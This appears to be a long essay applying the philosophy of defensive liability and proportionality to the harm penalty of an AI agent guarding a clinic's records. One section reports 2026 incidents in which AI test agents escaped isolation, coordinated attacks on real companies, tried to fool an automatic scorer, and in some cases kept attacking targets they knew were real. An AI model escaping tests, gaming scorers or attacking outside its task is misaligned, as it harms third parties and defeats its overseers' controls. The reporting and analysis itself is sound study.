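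Some philosophers doubt that liability requires responsibility. Tadros's *Duty and Liability* gives the example of a child drowning in a pond while you lie unconscious on the bank. Someone can save the child only by pushing you in. The child can then climb out, but you will lose a finger. Tadros thinks this is permissible because, had you been awake, you would have had a duty to agree to it. On his view, you are therefore liable to lose the finger although you did nothing to endanger the child. This account gives a designer little help in identifying attackers, because the duty falls on any bystander who is close enough.

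### The moral status account

Quong agrees with the responsibility account about Homeowner but disagrees with it about Driver. On his moral status account, liability depends on whether someone treats other people as if they lacked rights that they in fact have.

Homeowner's evidence justifies shooting the man at the door only if she assumes he is liable to be shot. He isn't, so she treats him as if he lacked a right that he has. Careful driving requires no such assumption. Society permits it because the benefits are worth the risks, with pedestrians' interests taken into account. Quong infers that pedestrians have no right that others refrain from careful driving, so Driver has not treated anyone as lacking a right they have, and she keeps her own right not to be killed. Caller and Falling Person also keep theirs.

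These two verdicts are the account's main attraction, since many people feel that Driver is much less like an attacker than Homeowner is. The account also avoids having to decide how small a risk is enough. Otsuka accepts that Quong has found a deep difference, but he thinks it only makes Driver liable to less harm. He imagines a case in which the driver has been thrown from the car and a young child is alone inside. The pedestrian has a stronger justification for blowing up the car when Driver is in it than when the child is. Quong's permission for the pedestrian to favour her own life doesn't explain this, because it should be equally strong in both cases. Otsuka argues that the best explanation is that Driver has lost some protection and the child has lost none.

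David Clark raised three further objections in 2026, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. The first is that people can be mistaken about whether anyone is in danger, as well as about who has which rights. Someone who demolishes a building that she wrongly believes is empty makes no assumption about anybody's rights, yet she seems no less liable than Homeowner. The second is that people can wrongly believe they have a lesser-evil justification. Suppose Engineer turns the trolley towards Workman to save five people who turn out to be dummies. She accepts that Workman has a right not to be killed but thinks it is overridden, so on Quong's account she is not liable. The third is that the most plausible reading of treating someone "as if" he lacked rights leads back to Thomson's causal account. The first two objections count against Quong's account even for someone who rejects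 the third, because the demolisher and Engineer both choose to do something dangerous on the basis of a mistake, just as Homeowner does.

The four accounts' verdicts are below. Most of the entries for Caller come from applying another account's principle to a case that McMahan devised for his own.

| Account | Attacker | Driver | Homeowner | Caller | Falling Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability (Ferzan) | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
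| Causal (Thomson) | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Responsibility (McMahan, Otsuka) | Liable | Liable | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Moral status (Quong) | Liable | Not liable | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |

### Whether there must be a victim

In all four accounts, a person becomes liable only by threatening to wrong somebody. *In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich, 2025) rejects this condition and requires only that the person would be acting impermissibly, all things considered.

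In one example, Alma can either conserve resources or deplete them. If she depletes them, people will live slightly better for a century, but people several centuries later will live much worse, though their lives will still be worth living. Her choice affects who is born, so the people who live in the depleted future would not have existed if she had conserved the resources. Depletion therefore doesn't make them worse off, and it is hard to see whose rights she violates. Yet depleting the resources still seems wrong, and it seems that someone could harm Alma to some extent to stop her without wronging her.

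Bowen and Goodrich give two reasons to think that Alma is liable and that harming her is not just a lesser evil, as a critic might say. First, they think nobody would owe her compensation, though victims of a lesser-evil harm are owed it. Second, they imagine a bomb that will prevent the depletion and injure either Alma or an uninvolved woman, Bea, as a side effect. If neither were liable, there would be no reason to injure one rather than the other, but surely the bomb should injure Alma.

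This case won't persuade anyone who thinks that Alma wrongs future people or that depletion is permissible, so Bowen and Goodrich offer others. In one, a man validly consents to being killed so that a stranger can avoid ten hours of migraine. His killer would act wrongly without violating the man's rights, and Bowen and Goodrich think someone could use some force to stop the killer, though not lethal force. In another, Sid tortures his cat for fun. On a view that gives rights to people but not to animals, he wrongs nobody, but it would still be permissible to stamp on his foot to make him stop. The two disagree with each other about whether all animals that can suffer have a right not to be made to suffer, so Sid's case is aimed at readers who already think that animals lack such a right.

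The side-effect penalty cannot represent Alma's wrong, because the people in the depleted future have no better baseline to fall below. To make the agent protect the future from Alma, a designer would need to add a separate term to the reward. The proposal also gives only a necessary condition for liability, so it does not specify which wrong acts make people liable. If a designer treated the condition as sufficient, the agent could reduce anyone's protection whenever it judged that the person was acting wrongly, which is a much larger power than stopping attacks.

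### What the agent would have to detect

The four accounts also differ in how much the agent must know about a person, which matters more to a designer than to a philosopher, who can stipulate the facts. To apply the accounts to the clinic, suppose its records are about to disappear and one of five people is the cause.

The intruder is deleting the clinic's files out of spite. An administrator has installed a well-tested update, knowing that updates occasionally damage data, and a freak fault has made it start erasing files. A technician at a nearby hospital sees traffic from the clinic that looks exactly like an attack on the hospital's patient records, so he starts wiping the clinic's server to stop it. A nurse is about to press "print", unaware that somebody has rigged the command to delete everything. Finally, the explosion is throwing the receptionist against the switch that erases the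 server, and the agent can protect the switch only by closing a steel cover on her hand.

On Thomson's account, the agent needs to trace the movement or command that will cause the damage and check that the threat is unjust. All four accounts require the second check, since deleting a file at the patient's own request threatens nobody's rights. Thomson's account is the easiest to apply because the agent can often learn from activity logs who issued a command. But it removes protection from the nurse and the receptionist. Worse, it lets malicious people use the agent against anyone they like. Someone who wants the nurse locked out, or her computer wiped, only has to rig her print command and let the agent respond.

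The responsibility account protects her, but the agent then has to find out what each person knew about the risk, whether he was in control of his actions, and whether he had an objective justification. The agent could approximate what people knew about the risk as McMahan does, by treating some types of activity as dangerous, such as installing updates but not printing. Administrators would lose protection for doing their ordinary work if the list were too long, but a list that is too short would fully protect someone who knew he was taking a serious risk, because his activity is normally harmless.

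To apply Quong's account, an agent must know what people believe about other people's rights. The technician thinks the clinic has lost its protection against him by attacking his hospital, so he is liable. Suppose another technician sends the same command because he believes the server contains only test data. He is mistaken about the danger, not about anyone's rights, so by Clark's reasoning Quong's account leaves him fully protected. The two commands look the same in the logs, and an agent that guesses wrong will give the first technician too much protection or the second too little.

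To apply Ferzan's account, the agent has to judge blame by weighing a person's intentions, evidence and excuses. Few defenders can do this during an attack. McMahan remarks that people defending themselves against accidental threats tend to have little or no reliable information about the other person's reasons, and the philosopher Bolinger notes that defenders acting under pressure and in ignorance are bound to make some mistakes. An agent that waits for proof of blame will hesitate over the spiteful intruder as well as the honest technician. An intruder who knows this can defeat the test by planting evidence that he has made an innocent mistake, just as someone can defeat the causal test by rigging other people's commands.

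How much these errors matter depends on how badly stopping the person would harm them. The nurse is not liable on three of the four accounts, but if the agent cancels her print command, she loses only a minute and the patients keep their records. If the agent's reward counts those records at all, the agent can accept the small penalty for her lost minute and stop her anyway. An error about the receptionist is much more serious, because an agent that wrongly treats her as liable may break her hand to save files that the clinic could have restored from a backup.

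## Helpers, bluffers, provokers and AI agents sent by others

The person who rigged the nurse's print command never deletes a file himself. He is far more to blame than she is, but an agent that searches the logs for the source of the destructive command will find her name, not his. Many attacks depend on people like him, who supply a tool, assist or keep watch while someone else does the damage.

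### Suppliers, helpers and lookouts

The simplest rule would make only direct threateners liable, or at least liable to be killed. The philosopher David Rodin and the legal scholar Adil Haque have suggested this, and it fits the common view that causing harm is worse than enabling someone else to cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the rule with a case called Arrows, adapted from one by Helen Frowe. Andy is shooting poisoned arrows at Victim. Annabel makes the arrows, and Annika dips them in poison and hands them to him. Victim can save herself only by shooting one of the women. If neither is liable, it seems she must let Andy kill her, even though both women seem as bad as he is.

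Rodin and Haque can add an exception for suppliers who are working together with the attacker, which covers Annika and Annabel. Frowe disputes whether such repairs succeed, and her debate with Haque continues. In the clinic case, the exception may not cover someone who sells the intruder a stolen password without caring what he does with it, since the seller is hardly working together with him. It would be odd if indifference protected the seller more than loyalty to the intruder would have.

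Kaila Draper defends a more moderate view, on which suppliers can be liable but under stricter conditions. In her cases, a villain threatens to kill Victim unless he shoots an innocent person or reveals the code to a safe containing a gun, which the villain will use to kill that person himself. Revealing the code seems easier to justify than firing the gun. If people with a justification are not liable, which is disputed, Victim could keep his protection after revealing the code but not after firing the gun. A nurse who tells the intruder her password because he has threatened her could likewise keep her protection. The password seller has no justification, so he could still be as liable as the intruder.

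Some helpers contribute almost nothing. In a case called Bathtub, Bad Guy holds Victim down in a bath and offers $20 to anyone who helps drown him. Each of 110 helpers pours in one litre of water, and 100 litres are enough. No single helper makes a difference, because the other 109 would drown Victim anyway. Yet it seems that Victim may kill one of them if that is his only way to escape.

Several writers object that most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to become liable to be killed. Others doubt that causal contributions differ in size, or that their size could matter morally. For a designer, the case shows that counterfactual tests can miss helpers. Suppose 110 volunteers lend their computers to someone who is flooding the clinic's server with requests, and 100 computers are enough to crash it. An agent that measured each volunteer's part by asking what would have happened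 without her would conclude that none of them made a difference, and so would find no helper to stop.

In Redundant Lookout, Bob contributes nothing. He is supposed to keep watch during a bank robbery that the gang would have carried out without a lookout, but he falls asleep. The gang threatens to kill Witness, and a passer-by can save her only by shooting Bob, which will make the others flee. Bazargan thinks Bob is liable because he intentionally takes part in the robbery and means to do his share. The same idea covers members of a firing squad who know their own rifles contain blanks, because they are taking part in killing the prisoner even though they can't be trying to kill him.

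This kind of complicity depends on what a person has joined and why. An agent can't infer it just because people share a chat room, and it would have to distinguish Bob from a friend of the robbers who only knew about the plan.

It is also unclear which threats a liable person can be harmed to prevent. In another case, Evelyn and Fred have separately hired hit men to kill Wayne, who can survive only by using each of them as a shield against the other's hit man. If people are liable only for threats they contribute to, Wayne may not do this, though it seems he should be allowed to. But without that restriction, it is hard to explain why Fred isn't liable to harm that would prevent an unrelated murder far away. A cautious designer would keep the restriction and accept the seemingly wrong answer in Wayne's case. Otherwise, one attack on the clinic could make it permissible to damage the intruder's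 machine to stop anyone else's attack.

### Bluffers

A prankster points a realistic fake gun at a stranger and shouts, "Time to die!" The stranger shoots her. A detector that relies on appearances will classify the prankster as an attacker, though she was never going to hurt anyone and the shot prevented no harm. Still, the stranger does not seem to have wronged her. McMahan and Frowe infer that she is liable because she culpably created a situation in which someone had to be harmed.

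Clark (2025), in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, rejects that inference by distinguishing a right from the moral "perks" that usually come with it. He thinks the prankster keeps her right not to be harmed but loses her standing to complain, her claim to compensation, her permission to fight back, and her claim on other people to defend her. This explains why she seems to have no grievance without treating her as if she had endangered someone.

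In *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, Bolinger instead argues that people are entitled to a fair distribution of the risk of suffering unjust harm, and that a social norm about signals helps determine what this requires of them. Pointing a gun at someone is plausibly a signal that people can be expected to avoid, but ringing a doorbell isn't. This approach can therefore distinguish the prankster from the innocent twin on Homeowner's doorstep, even though both look dangerous to the person they meet.

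Suppose a patient emails the clinic threatening to erase every record at noon, but has no way to do it. The agent could lock his patient account. If bluffers are liable, a proportionate lock adds nothing to the penalty whether or not he is bluffing. If Clark is right, the harm of the lock counts in full if he is bluffing, which gives the agent a reason to check before acting. The perks the patient has lost don't appear in the penalty, since they concern what the clinic owes him afterwards and who should come to his aid. The drawback is that the agent can't tell a real attacker from a bluffer before it checks, so its hesitation protects real attackers too.

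### Provokers

Enemy wants to punch Rival, so he insults Rival's mother to provoke an attack. Once Rival raises a fist, Enemy can avoid the blow only by striking first. An agent that looks for the first act of violence will identify Rival as the attacker and Enemy as the person to protect.

Kimberly Ferzan agrees that Rival may not throw the punch and that the insult does not make Enemy liable to it. But she thinks that because Enemy engineered the need for defence, he may defend himself only against harm that goes beyond the reaction he predicted. Lisa Hecht objects that this can treat an insult more severely than an assault. On Ferzan's view, Enemy loses the right to defend his life if he foresees that his insult will make Rival try to kill him. He would have kept that right if he had punched Rival and met a lethal response, although punching someone is the more serious wrong.

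Jonas Haeg (2024) thinks Enemy's plan matters less than the insult's effect on Rival's self-control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that Enemy's defensive rights are weaker only if Enemy could reasonably foresee that the insult would undermine that self-control. Enemy then has a duty to protect Rival from the result. If Rival stays perfectly calm and takes the opportunity to hit Enemy, Enemy keeps his full defensive rights, even though he wanted the fight.

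The two explanations give different results for decoys. Suppose the clinic puts a fake patient database online, and its agent wipes the machine of anybody who breaks in. The decoy doesn't undermine anyone's self-control, so Haeg's reason for weakening the clinic's defensive rights does not apply. Ferzan (2013), in *Provocateurs*, discusses a similar tactic in the film *Death Wish*, where Charles Bronson's character poses as an easy victim so that muggers will attack him. She objects that he becomes a vigilante and usurps the role of the state. This objection also applies to the agent that wipes machines, but it is much weaker against a decoy that only records who has visited.

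The penalty can also encourage provocation, a problem the philosophers had no reason to consider. Under full exclusion, an agent that could do its other work faster without someone around has a reason to provoke him into attacking, so that harm to him stops counting. The bounded exemption weakens this incentive because it exempts less of that harm. To remove the incentive, the designer would have to count in full any harm that the agent made necessary by provoking him.

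### When the attacker is an AI agent

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

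Their division of labour resembles the one in Arrows. One agent found working credentials and posted them for the others, while several coordinators assigned tasks. A defence aimed only at direct threateners would have left the coordinators running.

The evidence about blame is mixed. OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent (Fortune, 2026), and a Hugging Face employee formed a similar impression. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and took part anyway. A student who breaks into a school to steal exam answers is to blame even if he has nothing against the school. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable.

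On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the target was real, and continued each time. Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its attack would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation after all. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

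If these agents had been people, the four accounts would have distinguished between them. Someone in Opus 4.7's position would be hard to excuse on any account. Someone in Mythos 5's position would have been mistaken about whether anybody was in danger, so his case would raise the same problem for Quong's account as that of the demolisher who thinks her building is empty. The responsibility account would treat him much like Homeowner. Someone who stopped, as the research model did, would no longer be a threat.

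Whether an AI model can be liable at all depends on what kind of thing it is. If it has no right against being shut down, shutting it down doesn't wrong it, whether or not it is attacking. If only moral agents have duties, as Thomson could reply about falling stones, an AI model that isn't a moral agent is no more liable than a stone. Even Bowen and Goodrich's looser condition requires someone to act impermissibly, which a stone cannot do.

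The hard case would be a system that has interests but isn't responsible for its actions, because the responsibility account would have to protect it as it protects Falling Person. A transcript that mentions the danger is some evidence that the system was aware of it, but not that it met Otsuka's other conditions for responsibility. A designer who doubts that programs have interests can leave programs out of the penalty, so that stopping an attacking one adds no penalty in itself. Losses to its operator, and to anyone whose machine it is using, still have to count somehow.

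### Operators and the owners of hijacked machines

Someone who deliberately sends an AI agent to delete the clinic's records is an indirect threatener if the AI is an agent in its own right, as Annabel and employers of hit men are. If the AI is only a tool, he threatens the patients directly, as an archer does, and he is liable even on the narrowest view.

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't send their models against anyone, which makes them more like Driver when her car goes out of control. But Driver had maintained her car, whereas OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By OpenAI's account, in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how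 significant this was, and the tests resumed. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users, escaped tests or faked results, so future operators will find it harder to claim they were surprised.

The table applies the four accounts to operators and owners. Its entries extend principles that philosophers developed mainly for direct threateners, so the entries are less certain than the verdicts on Driver and Homeowner.

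| Account | Deliberate sender | Careful tester | Tester who missed warnings | Owner of a hijacked machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Liable | Not liable | Liable if blameworthy | Not liable |
| Causal | Liable | Probably liable | Probably liable | Doubtful |
| Responsibility | Liable | Liable, like Driver | Liable | Not liable, if hijacking was not foreseeable |
| Moral status | Liable | Not liable | Liable if the test violated others' rights | Not liable |

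An operator's liability doesn't extend to everyone connected with it. If the clinic's agent blocked all traffic from a company whose test had gone wrong, the company's customers would lose service too, and each customer's loss should count in full. Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone, but a duty to repair damage doesn't by itself make an operator liable to defensive harm, as the example of the injured walker in the cabin showed.

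The owner of a hijacked machine usually has the strongest claim to protection. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, another company's cloud platform, and used it as a base. An agent that struck back at the apparent source could have destroyed that customer's work. The customer was a bystander, so the harm could have been justified only as the lesser evil. If connecting a computer to the internet, knowing that it could be hijacked, were enough to make its owner liable, almost everyone would be a potential target, just as McMahan's principle threatened to make targets of people who spread flu without knowing it.

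The owner's position can change once she knows what is happening. In a case called River, Jimmy is drowning and Sally could easily pull him out, but she doesn't want to get her shoes wet. Jimmy can save himself only by knocking her into the water, where piranhas will eat one of her fingers. Some philosophers think her refusal makes her liable to lose the finger, although she had no duty at the start to give up a finger for him. Haque holds that she is liable only to the burden her original duty required her to bear. Either way, an owner who ignores a warning and won't unplug her machine has less protection than one who was never warned. The clinic's agent therefore has good reason to contact the owner before it does anything to her machine, if the delay wouldn't endanger the records.

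## How much harm is proportionate to attackers, innocent threats and bystanders

Once the agent has established that someone is liable, it still has to work out how much harm that person is liable to. In a case called Slap, Victoria has spilled tomato juice on Angela's carpet, and Angela is about to slap her for it. Victoria can stop her only by killing her with a flamethrower. Although Angela is to blame and her threat is unjust, she isn't liable to be killed, so Victoria has to put up with the slap. Angela may be liable to a lesser harm, such as a shove or a bruise.

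A second case, Grenade, adds a bystander. Andy attacks Victor, who can defend himself only by throwing a grenade that will hurt both Andy and Billy, who has nothing to do with the attack. Victor is allowed to do much more harm to Andy than to Billy, so he can't just add their injuries together and compare the total with his own. McMahan therefore sets two limits, and throwing the grenade must satisfy both. Narrow proportionality limits how much harm a liable person like Andy is liable to. Wide proportionality limits the harm to people like Billy, who keep their rights, so the harm Victor prevents has to be much greater than the harm he does to Billy.

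The same killing can pass one test and fail the other. In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin (2011) imagines a villain who is attacking one innocent person and is also a famous surgeon on whom five other lives depend. His skill makes him no less liable, but killing him is no longer the lesser evil, because his patients would die too. Suppose the clinic's intruder is a pharmacist whose account releases the morning's prescriptions. If the agent locks the account, it can exclude his own loss from its harm penalty, but not the losses of the people waiting for their medicine.

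### How high an attacker's limit goes

The simplest limit would be that a defender may do no more harm than the attacker threatens, which Quong (2013), in *Proportionality in Defensive Harm*, calls the equivalence principle. This is too strict, because most people think that someone may kill if she has to in order to avoid being violently raped or left quadriplegic, even if death is the greater harm.

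Quong's explanation begins with the difference between a harm and a wrong. Albert would both harm and wrong Betty if he broke her arm without justification, but she would only harm him if she broke his arm to stop him, because he is liable. The equivalence principle would therefore always limit Betty to doing something less serious to Albert than what he was about to do to her, so she must be allowed to inflict some extra harm to make up the difference.

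The argument doesn't show how much extra harm is proportionate, and Quong doubts that anyone can calculate it precisely. He says the limit depends on the stringency of the right under threat, meaning how hard it would be to justify infringing it. A right is more stringent when losing it would hurt its holder more, when it matters more to her standing as a person, or when the attacker would infringe it in a worse way, for instance by using her as a tool. Betty's right to her life is stringent enough that she may kill Albert to defend it, but she may not kill him to prevent a broken finger.

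Rodin allows the defender to do less harm when only money is at stake. In his example, somebody who wrongfully threatens to cost you $1,000 is liable to lose $1,000. This standard may be the better guide for much of what happens on computer networks, where the losses on both sides are often files, fees and working hours.

Both philosophers think that a person can be liable without threatening any harm. Rodin describes a financial representative who is about to make a trade that his client has forbidden but that is certain to profit her. The client may do him some harm to stop the trade, even if her only reason is bloody-mindedness. The clinic's equivalent is an intruder who reads the records without changing them. If the patients never find out and he never uses what he has learned, their value functions may not fall at all. A ceiling calculated from their expected losses would then be zero,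 and every second of his interrupted session would count against the agent. A designer who wants the agent to protect privacy has to set the ceiling by the importance of the right, which the value functions don't measure.

In the formula for the bounded exemption, α × (H − E), narrow proportionality is a ceiling C on the exempt part E. In an example with invented numbers for Slap, the slap would do Victoria 5 points of harm, Angela's ceiling is 15, and Angela's death is a loss of 1,000. At most 15 points of that loss are exempt and the other 985 count in full, so an agent defending Victoria would not use the flamethrower.

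Setting C also requires a rule about which good effects can raise it. On Rodin's account, the only good effect that counts is preventing the harm for which the attacker is responsible. An attacker doesn't become liable to more harm if his organs could save a sick patient. Similarly, if wiping the intruder's machine would also free up bandwidth, the agent can't use that benefit to raise the intruder's ceiling.

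However, an attack can also have indirect victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which Amanda is about to break Valerie's finger just as Valerie is trying to save Billy's life. With a broken finger, Valerie can't save him. It seems that Valerie may do more to Amanda than she could if only a finger were at stake, but it is less clear that she may kill Amanda. The same question arises when an intruder endangers a patient by freezing the screens in an operating theatre. The ceiling on harm to the intruder should be higher than if only the screens were at stake, though perhaps lower than if he had attacked the patient directly.

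Harms to several victims can add up. Rodin thinks that killing a man to stop him breaking one person's arm is disproportionate, but that it could become proportionate if his action would break enough people's arms. So the ceiling for someone deleting 5,000 patients' records should be higher than for someone deleting one. But adding up trivial harms leads to absurd results. A man whose noise irritates millions of people isn't liable to a severe injury, even if the total irritation is enormous. Rodin tentatively suggests that harms shouldn't be added together when doing so would change the kind of defensive harm that is proportionate, and not just the amount. Without a restriction like this, an agent could add up a second's annoyance for everyone on a large network and conclude that it may destroy the computer of a man who sends nuisance emails.

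### Whether less blame means a lower limit

Quong uses two cases to show why many philosophers think that an attacker's degree of responsibility affects how much defensive harm is proportionate. In Stroll, Albert is lost in thought and negligently misses a warning sign, and his next step will send rocks down onto Betty and break her leg. In Revenge, he intends to push the rocks onto her because she refused to go on a date with him. In both cases, Betty faces the same broken leg, and Carl can stop Albert only by tackling him, which will injure him. Yet it seems that Carl is permitted to hurt Albert more in Revenge. McMahan and Rodin would explain this difference by Albert's greater responsibility in that case.

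Quong thinks the difference lies in the kind of wrong Albert is about to do, since deliberately breaking someone's leg violates a more stringent right than carelessly breaking it. To test this, he holds the wrong constant and varies only the blame. In Muggings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, Dave decides to mug someone violently and has no excuse, while Eric is about to do the same to someone else under mild coercion. In Assaults, Frank is mildly drunk because his friends gave him three drinks that he believed were non-alcoholic. He threatens to assault a man at the bar, and Gary threatens the same while sober. If blame affected the limit, Dave's victim could use some amount of force that Eric's victim could not, which Quong finds hard to believe.

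An earlier version of Quong's argument uses a numerical example. Albert is about to break Betty's arm, which is 30 units of harm, and she can stop him only by doing 90 units of harm to him. In the example, 90 is the limit for a fully responsible attacker. If Albert is acting under duress, his limit is lower, say 80. Betty would then have to let him break her arm, suffering 30 units herself because stopping him would exceed his limit by 10.

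McMahan again replies that the harm can't be divided. If you are 90% responsible for our predicament, I am 10% responsible, and one of us must suffer the whole harm, you are liable to all of it. He adds that I may owe you compensation afterwards for the remaining tenth. Quong can't see how both claims could be true. If you were liable to the whole harm, nobody wronged you, so it is unclear what the compensation would be for.

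Quong mentions another solution in a footnote but sets it aside. Liability could justify the first 80 units of harm, and the last 10 could be justified as the lesser evil, since they save Betty from 30. He suspects that this would produce odd results in other cases, but here it removes most of the practical disagreement. Betty may defend herself whether or not duress lowers Albert's limit, and the only remaining question is whether she owes him anything for the last 10 units.

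Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, defends the link between liability and blame against another of Quong's examples. Carl will break Albert's legs unless Albert cuts off Betty's. If a fully culpable attacker would be liable to be killed for this, a partly excused one like Albert seems to be liable to something less than death, so Betty may not kill him to save her legs. Bazargan answers that death need not be the most an attacker can be liable to. A fully culpable attacker might be liable to a day's torture followed by death, so Albert could still be liable to death alone. This answer is consistent, but it requires accepting that torture could be a proportionate defence, and some people would rather give up the link with blame.

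Rodin thinks that blame affects the limit only in some cases. If someone threatens property, his liability shrinks with his responsibility, so a partial excuse might reduce the $1,000 to $500. But someone who threatens a life is fully liable even if he has a very low degree of responsibility. On his view, you may kill a criminally insane attacker who will otherwise kill you, although the attacker is hardly responsible.

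Rodin's explanation is that a victim can recover money later. A defender has to act quickly, has a personal interest in the result and rarely knows all the facts, while a court has time, better evidence and no stake in the case. So when responsibility is doubtful and the loss can be compensated, the defender has reason to leave part of the matter to a court. This reason doesn't apply when the victim would be killed, because a court can't compensate him afterwards.

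For the clinic's agent, this means that the ceiling on harm to a person with a plausible excuse depends on whether the deleted records can be restored in time. A low ceiling is enough if the clinic can restore them overnight and bill the person, but the excuse shouldn't lower the ceiling if the deletion would hide a fatal allergy from a surgeon who is about to operate. Quong's view is simpler to apply, because the agent needs to know which right is under threat but not how far the person is to blame, though this simplicity isn't evidence for the view. Another of Quong's arguments is weaker when the defender is an AI. He objects that it is unfair to count the attacker's duress and ignore the defender's, but an agent protecting somebody else's records isn't obviously under duress.

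### A thousand attackers

Quong describes a thousand fully responsible people who are each about to press a button. Together the presses will kill you, unless you press your own button, which kills all of them. He thinks that all of them are liable, and that this would be true of any number. The reasoning behind this comes from the philosopher Frances Kamm, who holds that a defender should compare the wrong she is avoiding with the harm to each wrongdoer separately. If the harm isn't disproportionate in any of these comparisons, the defence as a whole isn't disproportionate.

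Quong considers a principle much like the reduced-weight design, which discounts harm to responsible attackers and then minimizes the total. In his figures, a broken finger is 10 units of harm and a death is 1,000. The agent must not kill an attacker to save someone's finger, so the attacker's death has to count for more than 10 units, which requires a weight above 1/100. If the agent may also kill a thousand attackers to save one life, their deaths must count for less than 1,000 units in total, which requires a weight below 1/1,000. No weight meets both conditions, which is a serious problem for the reduced-weight design.

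A separate ceiling for each attacker avoids the conflict. Death is far above the ceiling for someone who threatens only a person's finger, but within the ceiling for each of a thousand would-be killers. Under the bounded exemption, the would-be killers' deaths therefore add nothing to the penalty, however many of them there are.

Many people think it is also wrong to give no weight to the deaths of liable attackers. In an example of McMahan's, 500 soldiers are holding ten innocent people prisoner. It seems wrong to kill all 500 to free the ten, even if a single guard would be liable to death if killing him were necessary to free them. McMahan's solution was to assign each guard only a share of the wrongful imprisonment, too small to make him liable to death. Rodin prefers to say that every guard is liable but that a liable person's death is still bad. It counts for much less than an innocent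 person's death, but 500 such deaths can outweigh the freedom of ten people. On this view, the prisoners ought not to kill the guards, even though doing so would wrong none of them.

In *Violence in Proportion* (2025), a book on the puzzles that proportionality creates, Patrick Tomlin takes a similar approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads both him and Rodin as holding that when there are many attackers, the badness of killing them can outweigh the justification based on their liability. Kerah Gordon-Solmon instead denies that each attacker is liable, and McMahan has more recently proposed a separate proportionality constraint just for cases with many attackers.

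Rodin's solution is the easiest to add to the penalty. The designer counts an attacker's exempt losses at a very small fraction of the normal rate instead of at zero. In the case of the volunteers who lend their computers to flood the clinic's server, suppose a crash would do 50 points of harm to the patients in total, blocking a volunteer does him 1 point of harm, and exempt losses count at one hundredth. The agent would block up to 5,000 volunteers, but if stopping the attack meant blocking more, it would let the server crash. The ceiling still applies to each volunteer, so the agent couldn't wipe one man's computer even if the total left room for it. But the fraction of one hundredth has no basis in the philosophy, so the designer would have to choose a fraction.

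Any rule of this kind gives attackers a reason to recruit others. Under McMahan's division into shares, every new recruit lowers the limit on harm to each of the other attackers. Rodin's approach is harder to exploit because recruits offer no protection against a defence until the total becomes very large.

### What justifies harm to a bystander

Otsuka gives Falling Person, an innocent threat thrown down a well, the same protection as a bystander, partly because she is no more responsible for the danger to the man below than an onlooker at the top. If he may not kill the onlooker to save himself, he may not kill her. Rodin agrees and extends the point to some drivers. In his view, a careful driver whose brakes fail is in effect a passenger in her own car, much like a person thrown down a well. He finds it more plausible that a driver who took her eyes off the road for a moment is liable.

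On this view, only a lesser-evil justification could permit harming Falling Person, unless the man may give his own life extra weight, which is a separate dispute. A lesser-evil justification requires the harm prevented to be much greater than the harm inflicted, which it isn't when one life is at stake on each side. Philosophers rarely say how much greater it must be. Bazargan supposes, for illustration, that intentionally killing one person who isn't liable would require saving ten.

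Rodin argues that the margin depends on whether the loss can be made good. You may burn an acre of somebody's land to stop a wildfire destroying five, but you may not intentionally kill one innocent person to save five. Although the ratio is the same, only the landowner can be compensated. Rodin finds it extremely hard to think of a case outside fiction that would justify intentionally killing somebody who isn't liable and would otherwise have lived. He cites the 1884 English case *R v. Dudley and Stephens*, in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate the cabin boy. The court ruled that the killing wasn't justified, even though it was reasonable to suppose that they and the boy would all have died otherwise.

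By this standard, the agent needs a larger margin to justify harming the receptionist than to justify harming the night nurse. Locking the nurse out for an hour takes up her time, but the clinic can compensate her for it, so the agent could lock her out to prevent a loss a few times as large. The injury to the receptionist's hand might never fully heal, and no payment would make up for that.

How the harm comes about also matters. Quong compares Trolley with a case in which Betty can stop the trolley only by pushing Albert off an overpass into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but many people think only turning the trolley is permissible. Turning it would save the five even if nobody were on the side-track, whereas the push works only because Albert's body stops the trolley. The agent would be using the nurse as Betty uses Albert if it steered the intruder into her files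 to keep him busy while it secured everyone else's. She might lose no more than she would from a locked account, but using her as bait needs a stronger justification, which a penalty based only on the size of her loss would not reflect.

To build in the required margin, the penalty needs to give more weight to harm the agent does than to harm it fails to prevent. Raising the nurse's caring coefficient doesn't achieve this. If the patients' coefficients rise by the same amount, the exchange rate between her losses and theirs doesn't change. If only hers rises, the agent will also protect her from the intruder ahead of everyone else, though she has no better claim to rescue.

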